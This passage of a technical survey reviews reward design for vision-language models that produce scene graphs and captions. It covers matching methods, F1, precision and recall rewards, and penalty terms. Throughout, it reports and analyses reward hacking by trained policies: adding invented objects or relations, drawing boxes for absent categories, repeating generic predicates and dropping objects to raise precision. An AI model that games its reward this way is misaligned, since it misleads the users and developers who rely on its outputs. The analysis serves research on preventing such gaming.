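If people cannot annotate every relation, a model might fill the gaps. In *Synthetic Visual Genome*, Park, Ma and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4 write graphs from scratch, with the objects marked in the image, but in one street scene it labelled a car as a stroller with a child. They therefore started from 33,000 COCO images that people had already annotated extensively, and asked GPT-4V only for the missing relations between selected objects. Geometric rules then filtered common spatial relations such as "above", and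 other models checked the rest. In a second stage, they trained a small model, Robin, on the resulting data, had it write graphs for 113,000 images, and had GPT-4o edit them.

| Reference | Made by | Images | Objects per image | Relations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | crowd workers | 108,000 | 35.2 | 21.4 |
| PSG | professional annotators | 49,000 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| RefinedCaps | GPT-4o and experts | 6,500 | 16.8 | 11.9 |
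| Synthetic Visual Genome, first stage | GPT-4V, from human annotations | 33,000 | 13.2 | 25.5 |
| Synthetic Visual Genome, second stage | Robin and GPT-4o | 113,000 | 19.8 | 42.3 |

More annotations do not always mean better coverage. Visual Genome's average of 35.2 objects per image, for example, includes duplicates, because workers often boxed the same tree or bench more than once.

The first-stage graphs have over four times as many relations per image as PSG, and the second-stage graphs over seven times as many, but it is unclear how many of these relations are false. Park and colleagues report that their geometric rules accept 95.1% of the human-annotated relations they apply to, so the rules rarely reject true relations, but this figure does not measure how many false ones they accept. Models improve when they train on these graphs, and a language model that cannot see the image answers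 questions about it better from the edited graphs than from the originals. Both results suggest that the graphs contain useful information, but neither gives an error rate.

Park and colleagues made the graphs as material for fine-tuning. A reward that used them as the reference could also penalise true statements when the graph lacks a relation, and reward hallucinations when the graph contains a false one. Some relations also go beyond what an image can show. In one of Robin's graphs, a man cutting a cake is "married to" the person beside him. This may well be true, but a policy trained on such references would earn a reward for guessing it.

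## Matching predicted objects and relations to the reference

Matching determines which predicted objects and relations correspond to which reference ones. Caption A mentions a rider, and the reference for the photograph lists a woman. They are the same person, but a program that compares words letter by letter would not match them. A true statement can therefore be counted as an error even if the parser worked perfectly and the reference is complete.

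Caption A names four objects (rider, helmet, horse and dog), and the reference has five (woman, horse, helmet, fence and grass). If labels have to be identical, only the horse and the helmet match. Precision is then 2/4, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.44. If the matcher also accepts "rider" for "woman", precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. The choice of matcher also changes what the policy learns:

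| Objects in the caption | F1 with identical labels | F1 if "rider" counts as "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| rider, helmet, horse, dog | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| rider, helmet, horse | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| woman, helmet, horse, dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the matcher requires identical labels, replacing "rider" with "woman" raises the policy's reward four times as much as leaving out the invented dog. With the more lenient matcher, only leaving out the dog raises the reward.

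### Labels, boxes and relations that nearly agree

"Rider" and "woman" are not synonyms, so a thesaurus would not pair them. Other labels, such as "person" and "woman", differ in how specific they are. If the annotator wrote "person" and the model writes "woman", the model has added a detail that can't be verified from the reference.

A common way to match labels is to compare their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how people use a word. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the words have little in common. *MomaGraph* (2025) uses the similarity of labels to score relations in its training reward. But words with similar uses can have incompatible meanings. "Man" and "woman" appear in much the same sentences, as do "left of" and "right of", so the embeddings in each pair tend to be close, even though swapping the words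 makes a description false.

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 for matching boxes is stricter for small objects than for large ones. If a helmet is 40 pixels wide and the model draws its box 15 pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 0.45, which is below the threshold. The same error on a horse 400 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.93.

Relations are hard to match for all the same reasons, and also because they can be paraphrased. For example, "sits on" may describe the same thing as "riding". A relation can also match only if both its objects do. Caption A contains two relations, (rider, in, helmet) and (rider, sit on, horse). Suppose the matcher accepts "in" for "wearing" and "sit on" for "riding". The caption then covers two of the three reference relations if the matcher has paired the rider with the woman, and none if it hasn't. One wrong decision about an object therefore misses one object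 and two relations, and it would miss more for a person who appears in five relations.

### The cheapest one-to-one pairing

A graph lists its objects in no particular order, and several may have the same label. The matcher therefore needs a rule for pairing them. Most rewards of this kind pair one to one, so a model that lists the same horse three times gets credit for it once. Chen and colleagues give every possible pair a cost and choose the pairing with the lowest total. For a predicted object with label $c_i$ and box $b_i$, and a reference object with label $\tilde{c}_j$ and box $\tilde{b}_j$, the cost is

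$$\text{cost}_{ij} = \lambda_1\big(1 - \text{sim}(c_i, \tilde{c}_j)\big) + \lambda_2\big(1 - \text{IoU}(b_i, \tilde{b}_j)\big) + \lambda_3 \lVert b_i - \tilde{b}_j \rVert_1,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the label embeddings, and the last term adds up the differences between the four box coordinates. That term is useful because IoU is zero for any two boxes that do not overlap, whether they are almost touching or at opposite ends of the picture. The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each part.

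In a different photograph, two horses stand side by side and a woman sits on the left one. A model lists a rider and two horses, but draws the box for horse 1 between the two animals and the box for horse 2 too far to the left. The table shows the costs with all weights set to 1, coordinates as fractions of the picture's width and height, and made-up label similarities. For the rider and the woman, the similarity is 0.6, the IoU is 0.875 and the coordinates differ by 0.05 in total, so the cost is (1 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.875) + 0.05, or about 0.58.

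| Predicted object | Woman | Left horse | Right horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | 0.58 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| Horse 1 | 2.16 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Horse 2 | 2.16 | 0.67 | 1.51 |

A simple method would take the pair with the lowest value first, then the lowest remaining pair, and so on. It would pair the rider with the woman (0.58) and horse 1 with the left horse (0.61). That would leave horse 2 with the right horse (1.51), which its box barely touches, for a total of 2.70.

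The Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest total instead. It begins by subtracting the smallest cost in each row from the whole row. This does not change which pairing is best, because every pairing uses exactly one cell per row. The rows become (0, 1.56, 1.81), (1.55, 0, 0.06) and (1.49, 0, 0.84). It then does the same for the columns, where only the last one changes, to (1.75, 0, 0.78). Now there is a set of zeros with one in each row and column: rider with woman, horse 1 with right horse, and horse 2 with left horse. No pairing can cost less than zero in this reduced table, so this one is the best, with an original total of 1.92. (When no such set of zeros exists, the algorithm adjusts the table further until one does.)

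The choice of pairing affects the reward. In the best pairing, both horses have an IoU of 0.52 and pass a threshold of 0.5. In the simple method's pairing, horse 2 has an IoU of 0.04, so it counts as both an invented object and a missed one.

### Pairs that should not exist

In its basic form, the algorithm pairs objects until one side runs out. If a model lists a rider, a helmet, a horse and an invented dog for the original photograph, the algorithm pairs the dog with the fence or the grass. This is harmless if the reward requires matching labels. But Chen and colleagues also define a graded object reward, which adds up label similarity, IoU and closeness for every matched pair and divides by the number of reference objects. Even pairing a dog with a fence typically adds a little to this reward, so a model can raise its score by inventing another object while the reference still has unpaired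 ones.

A cut-off can prevent this. *SGG-R3* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same cost but discards every pair whose cost exceeds a fixed threshold before choosing the pairing, so the dog remains unmatched.

*H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to the total instead. It trains models to answer spatial questions in steps, each with a sub-question, an answer and, usually, a box around the evidence. Because valid steps can come in different orders, it pairs predicted steps with reference steps using the Hungarian algorithm, here maximising similarity. It then adds up the similarities of the pairs, divides by the number of predicted or reference steps, whichever is larger, and subtracts a threshold, setting any negative result to zero. Suppose a model writes three steps where the reference has four, and the pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The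 sum of 2.0 divided by 4 is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves a reward of 0.1. A poor answer gets no reward, but a weak pair within a good answer still contributes. Dividing by the larger number discourages padding, because each step beyond the length of the reference reduces the contribution of the others.

### What matching objects first gives up

The methods so far pair objects first and check relations afterwards. This can go wrong when the objects alone do not determine the pairing. For example, the caption "A woman rides a white horse beside a brown horse" has no boxes, and both horses have the label "horse", so either way of pairing them with the reference scores the same. If the matcher picks the wrong pairing, the relation between the woman and her horse will not match the reference, even though the caption is true. A matcher that compared objects, attributes and relations together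 would find the pairing in which they all agree.

Graph edit distance matches predicted objects and relations to those in the reference. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses it to grade what models say about an image over several turns, and defines it as the lowest total cost of edits that turn one graph into the other. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces an object or a relation.

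Matching is difficult because there are so many possible pairings. Two graphs with 5 objects each have 120 complete pairings, two with 10 have about 3.6 million, and two with 20 have more than 2 × 10^18. When each pair's score is independent of the other pairs, the Hungarian algorithm can find the best pairing without trying them all, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of objects. Once relations count, the score for pairing the rider with the woman depends on which horse the matcher chose, so this method no longer works. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every graph. *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (2026) notes that approximate methods often fall back on pairing the objects alone.

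Small graphs with distinctive labels are much easier than the worst case, so some rewards can use the whole graph. *OrchDAG* (2025) does so for graphs of software tools that a language model has to call, with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{GED}(g_1, g_2)}{\text{GED}(g_1, \emptyset) + \text{GED}(g_2, \emptyset)},$$

where GED is the edit distance, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the predicted and reference graphs, and $\emptyset$ is the empty graph. If each insertion or deletion costs 1 and a replacement costs 2, this equals F1 calculated over objects and relations together. Caption B has two objects and one relation, and the reference has five and three. Turning one graph into the other takes five insertions, so the reward is 1 − 5/(3 + 8), or 0.55. F1 gives the same value, with a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/8. With these costs, the advantage of edit distance over F1 is only that it chooses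 the best pairing for the whole graph.

### Rewarding exact and approximate matches

Chen and colleagues tested how strict a matcher should be during training. Their model, R1-SGG, starts from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on annotated graphs and then trained it with GRPO, using one of three rewards together with a format reward:

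- Hard Recall is the share of reference relations that the model finds, with the strict conditions on boxes and labels described earlier.
- Hard Recall+Relax loosens these conditions, so that more outputs earn something.
- Soft Recall gives graded credit. For a relation whose two objects have been matched, the credit is the product of the similarities of the subject, the predicate and the object.

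For example, if the reference has (woman, riding, horse) and the model writes (rider, on, horse), Hard Recall gives no credit. If the subject, predicate and object similarities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1, Soft Recall gives 0.3.

They trained on 56,224 images from VG150 and tested on 5,000 others. In separate experiments on PSG, they used 46,563 training images and 2,186 test images. The table shows the main results with Hard Recall, as Feng and colleagues list them. Mean recall again gives every predicate equal weight.

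| Model and training | VG150: unusable outputs (%) | VG150: recall / mean recall (%) | PSG: unusable outputs (%) | PSG: recall / mean recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 4.8 / 1.0 | 9.8 | 21.8 / 13.8 |
| 2 billion, with reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 21.1 / 7.5 | 2.7 | 38.5 / 31.2 |
| 7 billion, fine-tuned | 39.5 | 9.6 / 3.3 | 1.0 | 24.7 / 17.1 |
| 7 billion, with reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 23.8 / 11.4 | 0.0 | 43.5 / 33.7 |

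Most of the smaller model's large gain on VG150 may come from better formatting. If an unusable output counts as zero recall, the fine-tuned model recalled about 19% of the relations in the images where it produced a usable graph, compared with 21% after reinforcement learning. This comparison favours the fine-tuned model if its usable outputs were mostly for simple images. The larger model's result on PSG is much better evidence that the reward improved the content of the graphs, since only 1% of outputs were unusable before reinforcement learning and recall still rose by 19 points. Both gains are in recall, which does not penalise false relations, and R1-SGG outputs many relations that the reference lacks.

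The comparison of the three rewards used the 7-billion-parameter model on VG150. Average precision measures how well the model detects objects.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Mean recall (%) | Average precision for objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Recall | 23.75 | 11.43 | 19.47 |
| Hard Recall+Relax | 24.05 | 9.61 | 19.93 |
| Soft Recall | 21.92 | 5.61 | 18.73 |

Soft Recall did worst on every measure, even though its graded credit gives the policy more reward for the closer of two wrong answers. It lowered recall by less than 2 points but halved mean recall.

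### Why graded credit did worse

Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward should agree with the evaluation metric, even if fewer outputs receive any reward. Hard Recall is the only one of the three rewards that applies the same test as the metric.

This explanation only partly fits the results. Hard Recall is aligned with recall, so its advantage should appear there, but Hard Recall+Relax scored 0.3 points higher. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the explanation. Hard Recall's clear advantage is in mean recall, which none of the three rewards measures.

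Another explanation is that graded credit rewards near misses, and a common, general predicate is a near miss for many others. Suppose annotators describe a person on a horse as "riding" in 40% of cases, "on" in 30% and "sitting on" in 30%. If only exact matches count, "riding" is the best choice, with an expected credit of 0.40. Suppose instead that similar predicates get partial credit, and that "on" has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of 0.4 to each other. The expected credit is then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.73 for "riding" and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 for "on". The policy gets more credit by writing "on" every time, although "on" matches the annotation exactly less often than "riding" does.

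This would mainly hurt rare predicates and leave overall recall almost unchanged, which matches the table. According to Feng and colleagues, the 15 most common of VG150's 50 predicates account for 94.6% of its relations, so a policy can fail on most of the other 35 with little effect on recall, while mean recall drops sharply.

Feng and colleagues also provide a test of the first explanation. Their reward multiplies the similarity of the whole triplet by that of the predicate, and gives the rarest predicates up to three times the weight of the most common. A second part of the reward groups similar reference relations into clusters and rewards predictions close to a cluster, even if the subject and object don't match exactly. This reward is clearly not aligned with recall, yet it did better than a standard recall reward when both started from the same fine-tuned model. On VG150, recall rose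 from 34.6% to 36.0% and mean recall from 13.9% to 14.8%. On PSG, recall rose from 50.4% to 52.5% and mean recall from 42.3% to 44.3%.

So a reward need not align with the metric to give a good result, and graded credit is not always harmful. This experiment is consistent with the near-miss explanation, since extra weight for rare predicates should counteract the bias towards "on". But it does not confirm that explanation, because the weights, the similarity and the clusters all changed at once. The cluster reward also has no one-to-one rule and, as Feng and colleagues define it, increases with the number of predictions near a matched cluster, so some of the gain in recall could come from writing more relations. Soft Recall may also have done worse because its formula for relations uses only labels once the objects are matched, so a badly placed box does not reduce the credit for a relation.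 Retraining with Soft Recall and changing only the predicate weights would be a more direct test.

### Exact rules first, a language model for disputes

Strict matching rejects correct synonyms, and similarity scores accept wrong answers that resemble the correct one. Makarov and colleagues evaluate scene graphs with a third method. They pair objects with the Hungarian algorithm, using only the IoU of their boxes and ignoring the labels. If the labels of a pair are identical, the match counts. If they differ, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, is given both labels and the rest of the scene and classifies whether the labels mean the same thing in this context. Once both objects of a relation are paired, the predicates go through the same two steps. The language model might accept "man" for "person" or "parked on" for "on", but it never grades the whole graph. Precision, recall and F1 are still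 calculated by counting matches.

This suits cases like the rider and the woman. Their boxes largely coincide, so the language model only has to check whether "rider" can describe the woman in this scene. If a caption has no boxes, the pairs have to be found another way.

The researchers report both strict and soft scores on PSG. The overall score averages the F1 for objects and the F1 for relations.

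| Model | Objects, strict / soft | Relations, strict / soft | Overall, strict / soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.292 / 0.477 | 0.117 / 0.158 | 0.204 / 0.318 |
| R1-SGG | 0.410 / 0.592 | 0.158 / 0.176 | 0.284 / 0.386 |
| SceneGraphVLM | 0.630 / 0.640 | 0.253 / 0.280 | 0.442 / 0.460 |

Most of the increase for Gemini-3-flash and R1-SGG comes from object labels. SceneGraphVLM, which Makarov and colleagues trained on PSG with a reward that requires identical labels, gains very little because it already uses the dataset's words. The models stay in the same order, but SceneGraphVLM's lead over R1-SGG shrinks from 0.158 to 0.074. If the language model's decisions are right, more than half of the lead under strict matching came from differences in word choice. The lead would also shrink if the language model accepted wrong labels.

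The same procedure could supply a training reward, since it asks the language model only narrow questions about labels that aren't identical. It would still add many language model calls per training step. Makarov and colleagues sample 12 graphs per image during reinforcement learning, and each graph could contain several disputed labels.

### Graphs that change over time

Videos add another matching problem, because the program has to pair whole graphs before it can compare the objects in them. In *ChronoGraph*, Zhang, Gwiazda and colleagues (2026) train models to describe an interaction as a series of graphs, one for each state of the scene, with the actions that lead from one to the next. Suppose the reference has three states: the drawer is closed, the drawer is open, and the cup is out of the drawer. A model adds a state between the first and second, in which the drawer is half open.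 If the program pairs the graphs by position, it compares the half-open drawer with the open one and the open drawer with the removed cup, so the extra state makes every state after it look wrong.

The Hungarian algorithm could find better pairs, but it ignores order, so it could give full credit to a model that describes the drawer opening after the cup comes out. Peh's team wanted this freedom for reasoning steps, but events in a video have a fixed order. Zhang, Gwiazda and colleagues therefore use Needleman–Wunsch alignment, a method from 1970 for comparing protein sequences. It pairs states in order and can leave a state on either side unpaired. For the first $i$ predicted and the first $j$ reference states, the best score in its standard form is

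$$F(i,j) = \max\big\{F(i-1,j-1) + s_{ij},\;\; F(i-1,j) - g,\;\; F(i,j-1) - g\big\},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two latest states and $g$ is the cost of skipping one. The three options are to pair these states, skip the predicted one or skip the reference one. The program fills in a table of these scores from the beginning of both sequences and then traces the best path back. In the example, it skips the half-open drawer and pairs the other three states correctly.

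The similarity of two states combines the agreement of their descriptions, such as "open" or "closed", with a soft F1 for the names of their objects. The descriptions are necessary because successive states often contain the same objects, and a drawer has the same name whether it is open or closed. Soft precision averages each predicted name's score with its best match in the reference, and soft recall averages each reference name's score with its best match in the prediction. Several predicted names can match the same reference name, so "rider" and "woman" could both match one reference woman without lowering precision.

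After alignment, the reward compares names, relations, positions and changes between states. Adding this graph reward to a reward for correct answers raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on the paper's own benchmark from 73.0 to 75.2, and its accuracy on VLM4D, a separate test of video understanding, from 65.4% to 67.1%. These modest gains show the value of the graph reward as a whole, but not how much alignment contributes, because the comparison did not include a graph reward that pairs states by position.

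## Turning matches into a score: precision, recall and penalties

Suppose a caption names $n$ objects, the reference contains $m$, and the matcher finds $k$ matches. Precision is $k/n$, recall is $k/m$, and F1 is $2k/(n+m)$. If the matcher accepts "rider" for "woman", the three captions of the woman on horseback score as follows.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rider, helmet, horse, dog | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
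| B: woman, horse | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C: the list of ten objects | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision ranks caption B highest because it names few objects, all of them correct. Recall ranks caption C highest, although four of its ten objects are invented. F1 does not distinguish C from A, whose only invented object is a dog.

If the three captions form a group in GRPO, the advantages of A, B and C are 0, 1.22 and −1.22 with precision as the reward, and −0.27, −1.07 and 1.34 with recall. With F1 they are 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71, so the update makes B, the only caption without an invented object, less probable. A better reference would not solve this. If the annotators had listed the saddle, F1 would be 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.75 for C, so C would get the highest reward despite its four invented objects.

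The formulas also differ in when a guess pays off. Suppose the policy could add one more object, which has a probability $p$ of matching the reference. Recall can only rise, so any guess is worthwhile. Precision rises on average only if $p$ is greater than the caption's current precision. For F1, the condition is

$$\frac{2(k+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2k}{n+m} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{n+m} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

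At an F1 of 0.67, naming an object raises the expected reward if the object has more than a one-in-three chance of a match. This threshold never exceeds one half, so an F1 reward always favours adding an object that will probably match, and often favours adding one that probably won't.

A weighted version can require more certainty. The common $F_{0.5}$ score, which equals $1.25k/(n+0.25m)$, gives precision more weight than recall. Its threshold for a guess is 0.8 times the current score. Under $F_{0.5}$, B scores 0.77, A 0.71 and C 0.56. A reader who dislikes false statements would choose this order, though someone who needs a full inventory of the scene might reasonably choose another.

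### Precision alone and F1 in captioning

Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP separately with two rewards: 1 − CHAIR$_i$, which equals object precision, and F1, which they call the Object Consistency Score. They took the lists of true objects from COCO's annotations.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
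| 1 − CHAIR$_i$ | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

The model trained on the precision reward learned to write captions like caption B. It left out about four fifths of the annotated objects, and its precision was only half a point higher than that of the model trained on F1. It would still look better on CHAIR alone, since fewer of its captions contain a hallucinated object.

The thresholds above explain why recall collapsed. At a precision of 0.94, naming an object that is 90% likely to match lowers the expected reward, so the policy does better to leave it out. With F1 at about 0.80, the threshold is only 0.40, which could have let in many doubtful objects, yet precision stayed at 93.2%. InstructBLIP seems to have already been able to tell most real objects from invented ones, at least among COCO's 80 categories. The training method supports this reading, because the team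 froze the whole model and trained only 20 vectors placed in front of the prompt (plus a small network for PPO), which left the policy little room to improve its object recognition.

The evidence is limited because each figure comes from a single training run. InstructBLIP also dates from 2023 and hallucinates far more than recent models, so it had more room to improve. The reward and the test use the same measure, word list and kind of annotation, so the result mainly shows that the policy learned what the measure counts. In one of the team's examples, the trained model describes zebras "standing on top of each other", which the reward doesn't catch because it checks only that there are zebras.

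Captions also became shorter, from 110 to 81 tokens on average. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of speculative and redundant detail. The stable recall supports this explanation, but only for COCO's 80 categories. The SPICE score, which compares captions with human-written ones, hardly changed (10.9% before training and 11.0% after).

The share of hallucinated objects also fell in two further experiments. It fell from 22.5% to 7.7% when the team trained LLaVA with the F1 reward. On Visual Genome, where a language model extracted the objects and the vocabulary was wider, InstructBLIP's share fell from 22.3% to 15.6%. The team reports no recall for either experiment.

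### Recall alone in scene graphs

Research on scene graphs has long used recall as its main measure. This works for older systems because they attach a confidence to each relation and the evaluation counts only the top $K$, for example the 50 or 100 most confident, so every system is limited to the same number of guesses. A language model instead writes an unranked list of any length. If recall is also its training reward, each additional relation can raise the score but never lower it.

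Chen and colleagues trained R1-SGG with such a reward and evaluated its relations only by recall and mean recall. Makarov and colleagues later measured its precision on PSG and found it was 0.105, although its relation recall of 0.364 was the highest of all the models they tested. If these averages are taken at face value, R1-SGG predicted about 3.5 relations for each one in the reference, or roughly 20 per image.

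PSG's sparse annotations omit many true relations, so some of the surplus is true. Differences in wording explain little of the surplus, since accepting synonyms raises precision only to 0.117. In an example with several zebras, Makarov's team points to repeated spatial relations between similar animals and the background. Chen and colleagues found false relations such as (wheel, on, horse) in the output of a version trained without fine-tuning. Nobody has checked a sample of R1-SGG's unmatched relations against the images to see how many are hallucinations.

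Feng and colleagues guarded against excess additions for objects but not for relations. Their model first lists the categories it sees, and an F1 reward for this list discourages it from naming too many. The rewards for individual objects and for relations follow recall. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on extra relations generated by a larger model, which led it to write 11 to 13 more relations per image than it did without them. Reinforcement learning increased the number further. They report only recall for relations, so the added relations could be true ones that the annotators missed, invented ones, or a mix. They defend recall for objects because a graph should include plausible objects that nobody labelled. That aim is sensible, but recall gives no credit for finding such objects and only lets the model add any object without penalty.

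The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when $K$ is fixed. On Action Genome, a dataset of people handling objects in videos, Makarov and colleagues compared their model, SceneGraphVLM, with OED, an older type of system that ranks a large set of candidate relations. With up to 50 relations per frame, OED had a recall of 49.0% and a precision of 8.0%, while SceneGraphVLM had a recall of 27.8% and a precision of 38.7%. SceneGraphVLM therefore had a higher F1 than OED, at 30.8% against 13.4%, despite its lower recall.

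### Redundant boxes in object detection

A reward based on mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, can encourage a model to output too many boxes. mAP combines precision and recall along a ranked list of boxes for each category, then averages over the categories. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it as the reward when training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, to find objects. The prompt lists descriptions of things to look for, including one to three that are not in the image, and the model answers with labelled boxes.

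The official COCO program that computes mAP skips any category with no reference box. This matters little when scoring a whole dataset, because nearly every category appears in some image, but a training reward scores one image at a time. If the prompt asks for a dog and the image has none, the program skips the dog category, so a false dog box does not lower the reward. The policy learned to draw boxes for every category listed in the prompt. It also repeated the same boxes several times, and its answers grew much longer during training.

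To prevent this, Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that falls when there are more predicted boxes than reference boxes:

$$R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right) \cdot \text{mAP},$$

where $L_{\text{gt}}$ and $L_{\text{pred}}$ are the numbers of reference and predicted boxes. Ten boxes for four objects reduce the reward to 40% of its value. The table shows results on a selection of COCO images, with all 80 categories in the prompt.

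| Reward | mAP (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| mAP with the length factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

(The paper's text gives a precision of 57.6% for the last model, in conflict with its tables.)

Training with mAP as the reward lowered mAP at evaluation. Both used the same program to compute mAP, but they treated absent categories differently. The extra boxes left recall about the same. This result complicates Chen and colleagues' advice to align the reward with the evaluation metric, because a difference in how the two apply the same formula can be enough to steer training in the wrong direction. With the length factor, the model often reasoned about which objects were present before it drew any boxes.

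Multiplying recall by the same factor gives $k/\max(n,m)$, which is always the lower of precision and recall. Captions A, B and C then score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so this formula separates A from C, which F1 does not. However, wrong guesses don't lower the score until the caption is longer than the reference. Caption B could add three invented details and still score 0.4.

A length factor also assumes that the reference is complete. Shen and colleagues trained on a dataset whose annotators had marked every instance of each description, so extra boxes were errors. PSG's relation annotations are sparse, so the factor would mostly teach the policy how many relations annotators tend to write.

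### Precision terms and penalties for relations

Makarov and colleagues started from R1-SGG's recall-based reward and added terms against overproduction. A graph that fits the format earns 0.5 points. Correct object labels earn up to 1.5 points and accurate boxes another 1.5. Both object terms add up the credit for matched pairs and divide by the number of predicted or reference objects, whichever is larger, so surplus objects dilute them. For relations, with $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ as their precision, recall and F1, the score is

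$$3R + P + 2F_1 - (1-P)^2.$$

The last term, which the paper calls a hallucination penalty, squares the share of predicted relations that have no match in the reference. A similar term applies to objects. A perfect graph scores 9.5 points in total.

The share of unmatched relations is $1-P$, so the penalty acts as a second reward for precision, with a different shape, and doesn't require checking the image again. Because the penalty squares this share, a gain in precision reduces it more when precision is low. Raising precision from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the penalty by 0.17, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by only 0.03.

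To see what the extra terms do, suppose the reference has six relations. A short graph contains four relations, three of them correct, and a long graph contains 20, five of them correct.

| Relation reward | Short graph | Long graph |
|---|---|---|
| $3R$ | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| $3R + P + 2F_1$ | 3.45 | 3.52 |
| $3R + P + 2F_1 - (1-P)^2$ | 3.39 | 2.96 |

On recall alone, the long graph scores much higher than the short one. Adding the precision and F1 terms makes their scores almost equal, and the penalty then puts the short graph ahead. The penalty subtracts 0.56 points from the long graph for its 15 unmatched relations and 0.06 from the short graph for its one.

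Penalties of this kind create a problem when the reference for an image has no relations. Any relation the policy writes is then unmatched and brings the full penalty of 1, while writing none brings no penalty, so such images teach the policy only to leave relations out. To prevent the model from learning to write empty graphs, Makarov's team removed these images, which made up 1.9% of PSG's training images and about 17% of the training frames they selected from PVSG, a video counterpart of PSG. They also removed such images from the test sets, so their results do not show whether the model can recognise a scene without any relation worth naming.

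On PSG, reinforcement learning raised relation precision from 0.272 to 0.338 and recall from 0.194 to 0.217. It barely helped a second base model, InternVL2.5-1B. That model's relation precision fell from 0.230 to 0.222, its recall rose from 0.111 to 0.114, and its overall score rose from 0.324 to 0.325. The main benefit was fewer unusable outputs, which fell from 3.5% to 1.2%. Makarov and colleagues do not explain why the two models differed. One guess is that the second model, with such low recall after fine-tuning, seldom produced a clearly better graph for GRPO to reinforce.

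The reward cannot explain all of the difference between SceneGraphVLM's relation precision of 0.338 and R1-SGG's 0.105, because SceneGraphVLM had already reached 0.272 after fine-tuning, before any reward was used. The two systems also have different base models (Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and the older and larger Qwen2-VL), output formats and training procedures. The tests differ too, since Makarov's team measured a relation recall of 36.4% for R1-SGG, lower than Chen and colleagues reported for either size of the model.

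An experiment on PVSG is a better test because it started every version from the same fine-tuned model and changed only the reward. Each frame's prompt included the graph the model had written for the previous frame.

| Training | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| Reward for format, objects and relation recall | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.180 |
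| The same, with relation precision and F1 | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| The same, with penalties | 0.295 | 0.202 | 0.227 |

The recall-based reward raised recall by five points and lowered precision by one, as the formula predicts. The precision and F1 terms raised precision but lost some of the recall gain. Adding the penalties then raised precision by another seven points without lowering recall. This is good evidence that the formula affects what the policy learns, although it comes from one dataset and apparently one run per reward. It does not show that a separate penalty is necessary. The relation penalty depends only on precision, so a larger weight on the ordinary precision term might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

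### Scoring the changes between two drafts

The reward in SC-Captioner, by Zhang and colleagues, depends on what the model changes when it revises a caption, whereas all the rewards so far grade a finished output. The model writes a first caption, then is told that the caption is "not very good" and instructed to remove what is not in the image and add what is missing.

The FACTUAL parser extracts the objects from both captions and from the reference. Let $s(o)$ be the highest similarity between the embedding of object $o$ and that of any object in the reference. The central part of the reward for objects is

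$$\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{added}} \big(s(o) - \tau_a\big) + \sum_{o\,\in\,\text{removed}} \big(\tau_r - s(o)\big),$$

where $\tau_a$ and $\tau_r$ are thresholds. Adding an object that resembles something in the reference raises the reward, and so does removing one that resembles nothing in it. Clear successes earn an extra bonus. A separate punishment lowers the reward for adding objects that the reference lacks and for removing correct ones. Attributes have similar terms. Relations earn bonuses but no punishments, because they are harder to match reliably.

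Suppose the first draft is caption A, and the second replaces the dog with the fence. Adding the fence earns close to the maximum because the reference also contains "fence". Removing the dog may earn less than it should because "dog" and "horse" have similar embeddings. If their similarity is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, this part of the formula subtracts 0.1 even though the deletion is correct.

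A reward for improvement could also encourage a model to write a poor first caption and then correct it. Zhang and colleagues' training rule reduces this risk. Instead of GRPO, they use a simpler method that multiplies the reward by the log-probability of the second caption, so a positive reward makes that caption more probable and a negative reward makes it less probable. The reward doesn't apply to the first caption, which a KL penalty keeps close to what the model wrote before.

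They tested two base models on 500 images from DOCCI and on 500 COCO images, mostly of people, with captions from the Localized Narratives dataset. The table gives the figures for objects in the second draft, after fine-tuning alone and after reinforcement learning.

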